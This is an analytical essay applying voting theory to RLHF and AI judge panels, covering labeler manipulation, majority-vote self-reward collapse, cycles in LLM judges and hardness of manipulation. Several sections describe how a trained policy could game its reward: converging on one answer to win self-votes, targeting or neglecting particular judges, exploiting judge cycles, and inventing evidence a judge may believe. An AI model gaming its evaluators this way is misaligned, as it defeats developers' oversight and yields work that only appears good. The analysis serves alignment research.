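People who label training data may care about the resulting model, because they may later use it or want it to spread their views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this situation in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of k labelers compares pairs of responses, and an algorithm uses all the comparisons to choose a policy. A labeler's benefit from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and each labeler wants the final policy to score well on their own weights. The developer wants to maximize the labelers' average benefit.

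Existing methods can be manipulated in this model. In one of the paper's examples, we can think of the two features as technical detail and warmth. Style a scores 1/2 on each, and style b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Labeler 1 values only detail and labeler 2 only warmth, so a gives a total benefit of 1 and b gives 3/4. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the apparent total for a falls to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so the algorithm chooses b. Labeler 1's real benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

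A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the benefit of the worst-off labeler. Taking the minimum is strategyproof for rating one response, but not when the algorithm uses it to choose between policies. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one dishonest labeler can make the result of an averaging method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that none of the labelers actually cares about.

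Preventing these lies completely can greatly reduce the average benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. With ten labelers, that is a loss of at least 90%.

The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies Gibbard–Satterthwaite. If the method is strategyproof, it must either follow one labeler or choose from a fixed pair of options. Suppose there are ten labelers and the method follows labeler 1, whose favorite option is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine. Another option is worth just under 1 to labeler 1 and 1 to each of the others. The method chooses the first option, which has an average value of about 0.1, even though the second has an average value of almost 1. If the method instead chooses from a fixed pair, both options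 might be almost worthless to everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to methods that use chance.

Their proposed remedy, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids the bound by making further assumptions. It estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case allowed by the uncertainty in the estimates. The main assumption is that policies can set each feature independently, so that, for example, making responses more detailed never forces them to be less warm. Each feature is then either maximized or minimized, depending on the sign of its median weight. This is in effect a majority vote between two options, so a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating a weight.

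Estimation errors make the protection approximate. A labeler's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well. Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the chosen policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. That conclusion requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which it does if labelers' weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6 but the median is −1, however many labelers there are. The method would then minimize a feature it should maximize, even though every labeler was honest.

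### Leaving part of the decision to chance

The original theorem covers only rules that don't use chance, so a lottery might avoid its result. A developer could draw one ballot at random and choose that voter's favorite, which gives nobody a reason to lie. They could also draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that when voters can rank the options in any order without ties, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules in which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule never chooses an option that everyone ranks below the same other option, it must be a lottery over dictators.

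Such lotteries don't protect against targeting either. If the reward is the pass vote of one judge drawn at random from five, the expected reward is the average of the five judges' approval probabilities, so the policy has the same incentives as under the mean of pass votes, with more noise. If the lottery instead draws two responses at random and the judges choose between them by majority vote, B can still beat A.

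RLHF is closely related to a random ballot under strong assumptions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that chooses between two responses to each query. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of fixed features. They define a class of rules called voting by issues, which settle each query separately, based only on which of the two responses each person prefers. Under these rules, an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it. They prove that every such rule is strategyproof. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's result, because the assumption about benefits rules out many possible preferences.

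Standard RLHF pools labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model fitted this way gives each person the same expected benefit as a procedure that answers each query by picking a labeler at random and following their choice. This procedure becomes a strategyproof vote by issues in what they call the deterministic labeling limit, where labelers always choose the response they prefer. If each labeler also has the same share of the labels on every query, it becomes a random dictatorship.

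The deterministic limit matters because real labelers are inconsistent. Someone with a mild preference for one response might choose it only 60% of the time when comparing the same pair repeatedly. They could gain influence by choosing it every time, as if their preference were strong. In the deterministic limit, everyone already answers this way, so no one can exaggerate further. Kleine Buening and colleagues, by contrast, study methods that estimate how strong each preference is and then maximize the total, which makes exaggeration worthwhile. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, and that the model keeps the randomness it learned from the labels. Their result doesn't cover a policy trained further to maximize the learned reward.

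Even in this limit, honest people can do badly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. The worst cases arise when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The loss was limited in their four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. But under each of RLHF, the strategyproof rule and the policy with the highest total benefit, some of the 2,387 people who had compared language model responses would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

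### A policy that votes on its own answers

Sometimes a policy is itself one of several judges choosing among three or more responses, and then the theorem applies directly. Unless one judge is a dictator, some judge will sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences, and a policy trained on the outcome could learn to do this.

The more common case is training without reference answers, for example on math problems for which the developer has no solutions. The policy answers each problem several times, and the training algorithm treats the most frequent answer as correct, giving a reward of 1 to each sample that matches it and 0 to the rest. We don't need a theorem to see the weakness here. The policy supplies both the candidates and all the votes, so it can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

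*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and various others 25%. With enough samples, the wrong answer will almost always win the vote, so training on this problem alone drives the probability of the right answer to 0.

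Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed an extreme version of this when they trained several models with majority-vote rewards on 1,024 problems. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they get the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

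A milder form can be harder to notice. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The share of samples that agreed with the majority rose much faster when the reward was based on majority vote than when it was based on the true answers, but accuracy didn't rise to match. A developer watching only the reward would have seen steady progress.

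But majority-vote rewards often work well, which the argument about a single problem can't explain. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an experiment in which training with these rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on a standard math test from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only made the policy more confident in its existing majority answers, their accuracy couldn't have risen.

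Their explanation is that each training update combines many problems. They compared the update from majority-vote rewards with the update from true answers on the same samples. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction in five models. A problem's own samples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem, so a wrong label had little effect on that problem. In the first training batch of one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

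Wrong labels cancel in this way only if they push the policy in unrelated directions. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by using the same rule on every problem destroyed it. The rule flipped the labels of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

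This may also help explain why Qwen2.5-3B collapsed. A policy that converges on a single output makes much the same error on many problems, so a larger batch reinforces the error instead of averaging it out. Wilson and colleagues also report how far the errors align only at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw after 500. Even in Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on the true answers gave better results by the end.

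The policy's earlier training matters too. In the main experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only a model specialized in mathematics improved under majority-vote rewards, and it improved on both math and science. They then took a Llama model that had failed to improve and trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this, majority-vote rewards improved its results on problems outside the training set, and the improvement was larger if the model had also been trained on an additional 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training it on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect.

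Researchers have also tried to make the vote harder to exploit. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes one method that, as well as counting votes, checks whether the intermediate steps of a solution consistently support its answer. Such safeguards make training less likely to reinforce existing mistakes, but the reward still depends on the policy's existing answers. To detect a collapse, a developer needs some problems with known answers that the policy's votes can't affect.

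## What does voting theory say about a candidate that can choose its position?

Another branch of voting theory assumes that candidates choose their platforms strategically and that each voter honestly supports the platform they like better. A policy in training resembles such a candidate. How much it can gain by changing its position depends largely on whether the judges disagree about one issue or several.

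### Disagreement along one line

Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median voter's favorite wins when preferences are single-peaked. If three judges ideally want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, a 200-word answer beats every other length, because two judges prefer it to anything shorter and two prefer it to anything longer. In a 1957 book, Anthony Downs modeled political parties as teams that choose policies to win votes, which draws two competing parties towards the median voter.

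Downs's assumption that a party cares only about winning fits a policy trained on majority verdicts. Such a policy would settle on 200 words and stay there even if the third judge wanted 2,000 words instead of 600. That judge loses out, but the result is stable and easy to defend as a compromise. The assumption that preferences lie on a single line fits badly, since judges usually care about several qualities at once.

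### Disagreement in several dimensions

If the judges care about both length and formality, each judge's ideal answer is a point on a plane, and we assume that each judge prefers answers closer to that point. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives a test that goes back to Charles Plott's work in 1967. With an odd number of voters (here, the judges), a position is unbeatable if and only if every median line passes through it. If a median line misses the position, moving straight towards that line brings the answer closer to every ideal point on or beyond it, and those points belong to a majority of the judges.

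The test is very hard to pass, because one judge's ideal has to be exactly at the position and the others' ideals have to form pairs on opposite sides of it. No position passes when three judges' ideals form a triangle, because the three sides are all median lines and have no point in common.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that if no position is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes connects any two positions on the plane. Someone who controls the proposals and their order could therefore lead the voters from any position to any other. His *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended this result to any continuous preferences, provided no two voters have the same preferences, even locally. The chain can end at a position that every voter likes less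 than some alternative.

### Dividing a fixed effort among three judges

In a simple example, a policy has 100 units of effort to divide among three criteria. Each of three judges cares about a different one and prefers the response with more effort on it.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Loses 2–1 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 40 | 0 | Y |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 | Z |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 | X |
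| Balanced | 34 | 33 | 33 | X, Y and Z |

X, Y and Z beat one another in a cycle, and each of them beats the balanced response. The policy can beat any division by taking everything from a judge who has something and sharing it between the other two.

A series of majority votes can even lead to a response that is worse for every judge. If the panel starts with the balanced response, worth about 33 to each judge, judges 2 and 3 will vote to replace it with (0, 50, 50). Judges 1 and 2 will then vote to replace that with (1, 51, 0), and judges 1 and 3 will vote to replace that with (2, 0, 1). After three honest votes, the panel has chosen a response worth almost nothing to any judge.

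The same kind of cycle appears in real evaluations. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated the metrics in a benchmark as voters and language models as candidates. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched groups of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. But in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, the metrics' rankings were single-peaked in every subject, so Black's result rules out cycles.

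### How much of this carries over to training?

The example assumes that more effort for one judge always means less for another. This is true when a policy faces a trade-off, such as a length limit that forces it to choose between detail and caveats, but not when it can still improve on everything at once, as policies often can early in training.

McKelvey's chain also needs a series of votes in which each winner faces a new challenger. Training on a reward model has no such series, because the model gives each response a single score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no scalar reward can reproduce a cycle, because the differences between scores around any circle of responses add up to zero. There is also no chain if the judges always compare the policy with the same baseline. A chain is possible when the opponent is the latest version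 of the policy.

Removing the cycle doesn't remove the targeting, though. If the balanced response is a fixed baseline, the policy can beat it in one step by moving to X, Y or Z. Training a reward model on the judges' comparisons doesn't solve this either. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an idealized setting, standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often evaluators prefer them to the other candidates. If the judges compare every pair in the table, X, Y and Z each win 5 of their 9 votes, and the balanced response comes last with 3. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that under a cycle the fitted reward also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, so the ranking is partly arbitrary if the data cover the pairs unevenly. For example, if the data only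 compared Z with Y and Y with X, Z would rank first, although X beats it.

When the opponent does keep changing, some of the other assumptions behind agenda control fit better than others. According to Feld and colleagues, voters must notice very small differences and vote honestly on each pair without looking ahead. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, however different from one another. AI judges do usually consider one pair at a time, without information about what comes next. A policy has no direct access to the judges' preferences, but it can pick up a good deal about them from thousands of graded samples. The worst fit is the freedom to make big jumps. The three-vote collapse above required the policy to abandon a whole criterion at each step, while training changes a policy gradually, and developers often penalize it for moving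 far from the starting model.

Feld and colleagues show that small steps matter because majority voting also pulls outcomes towards the center. They use the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A position loses only to points between it and its mirror image in some median line. Since every median line touches the yolk, one vote can move the outcome outward by at most the yolk's diameter. For three judges at the corners of an equilateral triangle, that is 58% of the distance between two judges, so a few votes could move the policy a long way out. If the judges nearly meet Plott's condition, the yolk is tiny and moving the policy that far takes a great many votes.

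### Does a randomized winner help?

If every response can lose, a policy might do better by choosing among several at random. Halpern and colleagues describe a rule for this called a maximal lottery. The margin of one response over another is the share of evaluators who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that its average margin against every response, and every other lottery, is at least zero. For the four responses in the table, the maximal lottery picks X, Y and Z with probability 1/3 each.

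Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. It treats two policies as players in a game, where a policy's payoff is the probability that evaluators prefer its response to the other's. It trains a policy to do as well as possible against the opponent most likely to beat it, usually by having the policy compete with versions of itself. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that the resulting policy coincides with the maximal lottery and wins at least half the time against any other. In an experiment from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the population's preferences among three colors formed a cycle, and a model trained this way named each color about 33% of the time.

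This protects the policy from losing to a rival, but it doesn't protect every judge from neglect. The lottery never picks the balanced response from the table. Each judge receives 33.3 units on average, about the same as under the balanced response, but every response gives one judge nothing. If judge 3 represents safety, the policy spends no effort on safety in a third of its responses.

Allowing every possible division reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. One unbeatable lottery then gives each judge an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 66.7 units. Any rival division of 100 units wins an average of at most 1.5 of the three votes against this lottery, so the rival can't win more than half the time. Under the lottery, 45% of responses still leave some judge with less than 10 units.

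Randomization has no effect when there is no cycle, because a maximal lottery gives all its probability to a response that beats every other by majority. If three evaluators score response A 7, 7 and 7 and response B 9, 9 and 1, the lottery picks B every time, because two of the three prefer it.

The case for maximal lotteries rests on average welfare. Halpern and colleagues evaluate a method that uses only anonymous comparisons by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. For a maximal lottery, this ratio is at most about η/2, where a larger η means that evaluators more reliably choose the response they value more. No method can guarantee a lower ratio for large η, and the ratio for standard reward learning without a penalty for leaving the starting model is at least about η. This is a good reason to prefer the lottery when people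 have conflicting tastes, but it has little bearing on a criterion that every response should meet.

### Do AI judges' own preferences form cycles?

A single AI judge can also produce a cycle, not just a panel of consistent judges. It can prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If a judge decided every comparison by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples of responses would form such a cycle.

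Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had AI judges compare the outputs of three language models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23%, not far from the rate that coin tossing would produce. When the researchers showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaged its preferences over all the instructions, no cycles remained in its comparisons of whole models.

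However, a low average rate of cycles can hide documents with many of them. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) asked four judges to compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. In the worst case, a judge produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples for one document, where the maximum possible for eight summaries is 20.

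Other measurements of cycles vary with the judge and the task. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) found cycles in up to 6.7% of samples even with state-of-the-art judges, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) found more cycles in judges it had estimated to be less reliable. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found none among four models, one of which was clearly the best.

A policy might learn to exploit these cycles if the same ones recur, but not if they are random. *Voting with the Graph* treats them mainly as random error, and Gupta and Kumar reach a similar view because removing the cycles didn't bring the judges' rankings closer to human ones.

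Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, offer at most weak evidence against this. They had three small models decide which households should get housing aid first and which emergency patients a doctor should see first. In a standard model of noise around one true ranking, cycles become rarer as the number of items grows, but in their results the rate of cycles stayed roughly constant. They drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, though, so the rate should have stayed about the same on average whatever caused the cycles.

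Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a better test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models the same comparisons many times, varying the wording and the order. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Across all the models and tasks, the inconsistencies were larger than a single ranking with independent noise could produce. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, as if each model were a small panel and a different member answered each time.

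This would make a single AI judge open to the same targeting as a panel. But the mixture can't be the full explanation, because in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used essentially one ranking and the inconsistencies were still significant. These studies didn't train a policy against the judges, so they don't show that a policy would find and use the stable part of the inconsistency. If the pattern in GPT-4-Turbo is typical, the cycles mostly affect which of several similar responses wins, and a clearly bad response gains little from them.

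### When it pays to win more than a majority

In the earlier coalition calculation, a policy facing five judges under a majority rule stops once it has satisfied the three that are easiest to satisfy. Political scientists long predicted that vote buyers would similarly stop at a bare majority. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that a larger coalition can be cheaper if a rival can respond.

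Suppose five legislators care only about money, and a first buyer wants a majority. A rival with just under 12 to spend then makes counteroffers, and a legislator with two equal offers takes the later one. The rival can get any unpaid legislator for almost nothing, so the first buyer has to pay the others enough that the rival can't afford a majority.

| Legislators the first buyer pays | Paid votes the rival needs | Payment to each | Total cost |
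|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |

Paying everyone costs little more than half as much as paying a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder concluded that bare majorities should be rare. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found that one of their conditions for a bare majority was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted the correction and repaired the condition by also assuming that the winning buyer leaves some coalition members unpaid.

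The assumption of a rival candidate fits a trained policy worst. In ordinary training the judges vote once, and no rival tries to win them back. A developer could add one, such as a second model that reads the response and argues for rejecting it before the judges vote. This rival could defeat a policy with only three judges on its side by changing one judge's mind. Modeling the policy's appeal to judges as payments also leaves out shared skills that can please several judges at once.

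Noise can have some of the same effect as a rival. Suppose each judge the policy has won over still rejects a response 10% of the time, and the others always reject it. With three judges won over, the response passes 73% of the time. A fourth raises this to 95% and a fifth to 99%. So the policy has a reason to win over a fourth judge, which it wouldn't have if votes were certain, but very little reason to win over the fifth.

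*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* has an example in which bribing three members of a committee costs less than bribing two, even without a rival vote buyer. A member who dislikes the proposal needs a large bribe if their vote is sure to decide the outcome, and a smaller one if it probably won't. The effect depends on voters considering whether their vote is decisive, which an AI judge that only scores a response against instructions doesn't do.

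### Persuading a committee through some of its members

A candidate can also choose what to tell the voters. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study a project sponsor who needs a committee's approval. The sponsor may do better to inform a few key members and let their support persuade the rest than to give everyone all the information. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The sponsor benefits when the members' interests are similar, since the others can then infer more from one member's approval.

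A cascade can happen only if members know how others have voted. A panel of AI judges meets this condition if the judges discuss a response or see one another's verdicts before giving their own. A policy could then win the panel by convincing whichever judge speaks first or most influences the others. If the judges vote separately, the policy has to convince each of them through the response itself. The sponsor can also speak to members privately, but a policy usually can't, because all the judges read the same response.

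In Alonso and Câmara (2016), a politician chooses a test of a proposal, and all voters see the same result. Under majority rule, such a test can leave a majority worse off, because different results win over different majorities.

For example, suppose a proposal will take 3 units from one of three voters and give the other two 1 unit each. Each voter is equally likely to be the loser, and nobody knows who it will be. Each expects to lose 1/3 of a unit, so all three vote no. If the politician commissions a study that reveals the loser, the other two vote yes and the proposal always passes. Every voter is worse off in expectation than without the study, even though it was accurate and everyone voted sensibly. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal would fail.

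A policy can produce the same pattern over many prompts by neglecting a different judge each time, much as the lottery over X, Y and Z does. But the voters in Alonso and Câmara's model are better protected than judges in training. They know how the politician chose the test, they draw the right conclusions from the result, and the politician can't falsify it. A policy can invent evidence that a judge may believe.

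### Adding candidates and near-copies

A candidate can also affect an election just by running. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) showed that under any voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship, a candidate can sometimes change the winner by entering or withdrawing, even without winning. Tideman (1987) studied the special case of clones, candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone neither helps nor hurts the group it joins.

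The Borda count isn't independent of clones. Suppose three of five evaluators prefer response a to response b, so a wins. Now add b′, a slightly worse copy of b that everyone ranks just below it. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, b gets 7 points, a gets 6 and b′ gets 2. Adding b′ makes b the winner, although a majority still prefers a to b.

Standard reward learning ranks responses much as the Borda count does, so it has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters for language models because they often produce many paraphrases of one answer. The number of paraphrases in the data depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, but it can change the rewards. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can, however close they are.

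It is less clear that a policy has any incentive to produce copies on purpose. Strategic candidacy assumes that candidates care who wins, even when they lose. Suppose a developer samples a group of responses, has evaluators compare every pair, and rewards each response by its share of votes won. In the example, b gets 0.7, a gets 0.6 and b′ gets 0.2. The average is always 0.5, because every vote one response wins is a vote another loses. The policy therefore gains nothing overall by adding b′, and training makes b′ less likely. The copy still does damage, because it makes training favor b over a. The incentive could be stronger if a policy's samples became the data for the next reward model and the policy were trained to anticipate this, but ordinary training doesn't teach a policy to do so.

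*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts Tideman's idea to reward learning and makes it stricter by requiring that adding a clone leave the whole reward function unchanged, not just the winner. Halpern and colleagues describe the remedy as weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Ten paraphrases close together then share roughly the weight that one response would have had. The guarantee depends on the developer's choice of distance measure. If that measure places two paraphrases far apart because they differ in style, they count as separate answers, and adding more of them can shift the rewards again.

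## Does computational hardness protect a voting rule?

A voter who could gain from a dishonest ballot still has to find it. Under some voting rules, no known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time when there are many options, and researchers have proposed this difficulty as a defence against manipulation. It is a weak defence against a policy in training because panels of judges are small, the policy only needs a response that scores well, and even an honest policy has to search for such a response.

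### The proposal

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) suggests choosing a rule under which the voter can't work out which lie to tell. The paper compares this to cryptography, where deciphering a message should be easy for the intended reader and hard for everyone else.

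The measure of difficulty comes from complexity theory. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast method can check a proposed proof of "yes", though finding the proof may be slow. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem.

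In the voting version, one voter knows everyone else's ballots and asks whether any ballot of their own would make a given candidate win. Checking every possible ranking becomes slow as candidates are added, because five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, ten in 3.6 million and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

Many common rules, though, allow a shortcut. Bartholdi and colleagues' greedy method puts the favored candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking the favorite. In the earlier Borda example, b beats a by 8 points to 7, and voter 1 wants a to win. With a in first place, a has 7 points. Putting b second would give b 8 points, so the method puts c there. Putting b third would produce a tie, so d goes third and b last. The result is a, c, d, b, the ballot that won the election for a. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that the method finds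 a winning ballot whenever one exists under plurality (most first places wins), the Borda count, and two rules based on head-to-head contests, maximin and Copeland.

It fails for a variant called second-order Copeland, which chess federations have used to rank players. A candidate's score is their head-to-head wins minus losses, and ties go to the candidate whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving one candidate up a ballot can therefore help a rival who has beaten that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that finding a ballot that makes the manipulator's favorite win under this rule is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle, a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", into an election where the manipulator can make the favorite win only by satisfying all the conditions at once.

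Bartholdi and Orlin followed in 1991 with a result on single transferable vote, a much more widely used rule. It repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes those ballots to their next choice. According to Endriss (2009), in *Complexity of Voting*, they showed that manipulating the rule is NP-complete even when the election has only one winner, when it is also called instant runoff.

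### Coalitions and bribes

These hardness results hold only when there are many candidates. With only three, a single voter can try all six rankings under any rule. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007) therefore studied elections with few candidates, and found that manipulation can still be hard for a coalition whose members have different voting weights.

Ten voters with equal weights can combine the six rankings of three candidates in only 3,003 ways, because it doesn't matter who casts which ballot. With unequal weights it does matter, and there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possibilities. Suppose a coalition with weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 wants candidate p to win a Borda election against a and b, who each start 24 points ahead of p. All five members rank p first, which gives p 32 points, so neither rival can receive more than 8 points without finishing ahead of p. Each member must also rank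 a or b second, which gives that rival points equal to the member's weight. The coalition therefore has to split its total weight of 16 into two equal halves. It can do this with 5 + 3 and 4 + 2 + 2, and p wins if ties go in p's favor. Deciding whether a list of numbers has such a split is an NP-hard problem called Partition.

*AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010), a review of two decades of this work, reports that for most of the rules Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang studied, the weighted problem becomes NP-complete at three or four candidates. For a knockout tournament with a random draw, it stays easy up to six candidates and becomes NP-complete at seven. Manipulation can also be hard without weights. Under maximin, one manipulator can use the greedy method, but coordinating two is NP-hard.

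In bribery, an outsider pays voters to change their ballots. The simplest version of the problem is to decide whether changing at most B ballots can make a given candidate win. In other versions, each voter has a price, and in swap bribery the price depends on which two neighboring candidates the voter swaps. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe bribery as generally harder than manipulation for the natural rules studied so far. When voters have both weights and prices, bribery is NP-complete even under plurality.

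The earlier example, in which some of the five judges were harder to win over than others, was a bribery problem with equal weights. It was easy to solve because a policy that needs a majority can pick the three judges who are easiest to win over. Unequal weights would make the general problem computationally hard, but five judges form only 32 possible coalitions, few enough to check them all. Bribery is an imperfect model of training, though, because a briber deals with each voter separately, whereas all the judges see any change a policy makes to its response.

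### When the candidate does the manipulating

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and several co-authors have studied manipulation that affects all voters at once. They use the spatial model from the previous section, in which each voter prefers the candidate whose positions are closest to their own.

In *Manipulating Elections by Selecting Issues* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the manipulator chooses which issues the voters consider. Suppose all voters want universal healthcare and environmental regulation, and a slight majority wants to restrict immigration. A candidate who opposes healthcare, regulation and immigration loses badly if all three issues count, but wins narrowly if the campaign is only about immigration. A policy might similarly draw the judges' attention to the strongest feature of its response.

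Choosing the best set of issues is NP-hard even with two candidates. When positions can be any number, it is also NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the most votes the candidate could get. But if voters simply support or oppose each issue, the best single issue always wins at least half as many voters as the best set. Any voter won over by a set agrees with the candidate on at least half of its issues, so at least one issue in the set wins at least half of those voters by itself.

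Simple methods often do much better than this guarantee. Lu and colleagues tested a greedy method that repeatedly adds the issue that gains the most voters. In random elections with numerical positions and fewer than five candidates, it won roughly 80% or more of the maximum possible number of voters. These elections were small, with ten issues by default, so the researchers could compute the exact maximum for comparison.

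In *Election Control by Manipulating Issue Significance* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2020), the manipulator instead changes how important each issue is to voters. Controlling an election this way is also NP-hard with two candidates, but a fast method exists if the number of voters or the number of issues is fixed.

*Manipulating Elections by Changing Voter Perceptions* (Wu, Estornell and colleagues, 2022) offers the closest model to an optimizing policy. Its manipulator changes where voters think a candidate stands, up to a limit on the total change. The paper is motivated by political misinformation, but the mathematics also fits a policy that revises its response while staying close to its starting model. When the issues are yes-or-no, the manipulator's problem is NP-complete even with only two candidates and majority rule.

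The difficulty disappears when the number of voters is fixed. Suppose three judges care about 100 yes-or-no features of a response, such as whether it includes an example. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible responses. But each judge either wants a feature or doesn't, so the features fall into only 2³ = 8 types by which judges want them, and features of the same type affect the vote in the same way. The manipulator only has to choose how many features of each type to change. If the types are about equally common, that leaves about a billion combinations, and Wu and colleagues give a much faster method than checking them all.

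They also show that hardness depends more on the number of distinct sets of preferences than on the number of voters. A thousand judges with three distinct sets of preferences are as easy to handle as three judges with different weights. Hardness therefore protects a large and varied electorate better than a panel of a few AI judges.

Some versions of the problem are hard even with a small panel. Lu and colleagues' issue-selection problem is NP-hard with a single voter if positions are numerical and there are many rival candidates. But that hardness comes from having to beat all the rivals at once, so it doesn't arise when a policy's response is scored on its own.

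### Hard in the worst case, easy on average?

NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so typical instances may still be easy. Partition, for example, can be solved quickly when the numbers are small, as a panel's voting weights normally would be. Bartholdi and colleagues conceded in 1989 that real elections might be too small for hardness to matter and that good rules of thumb might exist. They also pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a worst-case result too.

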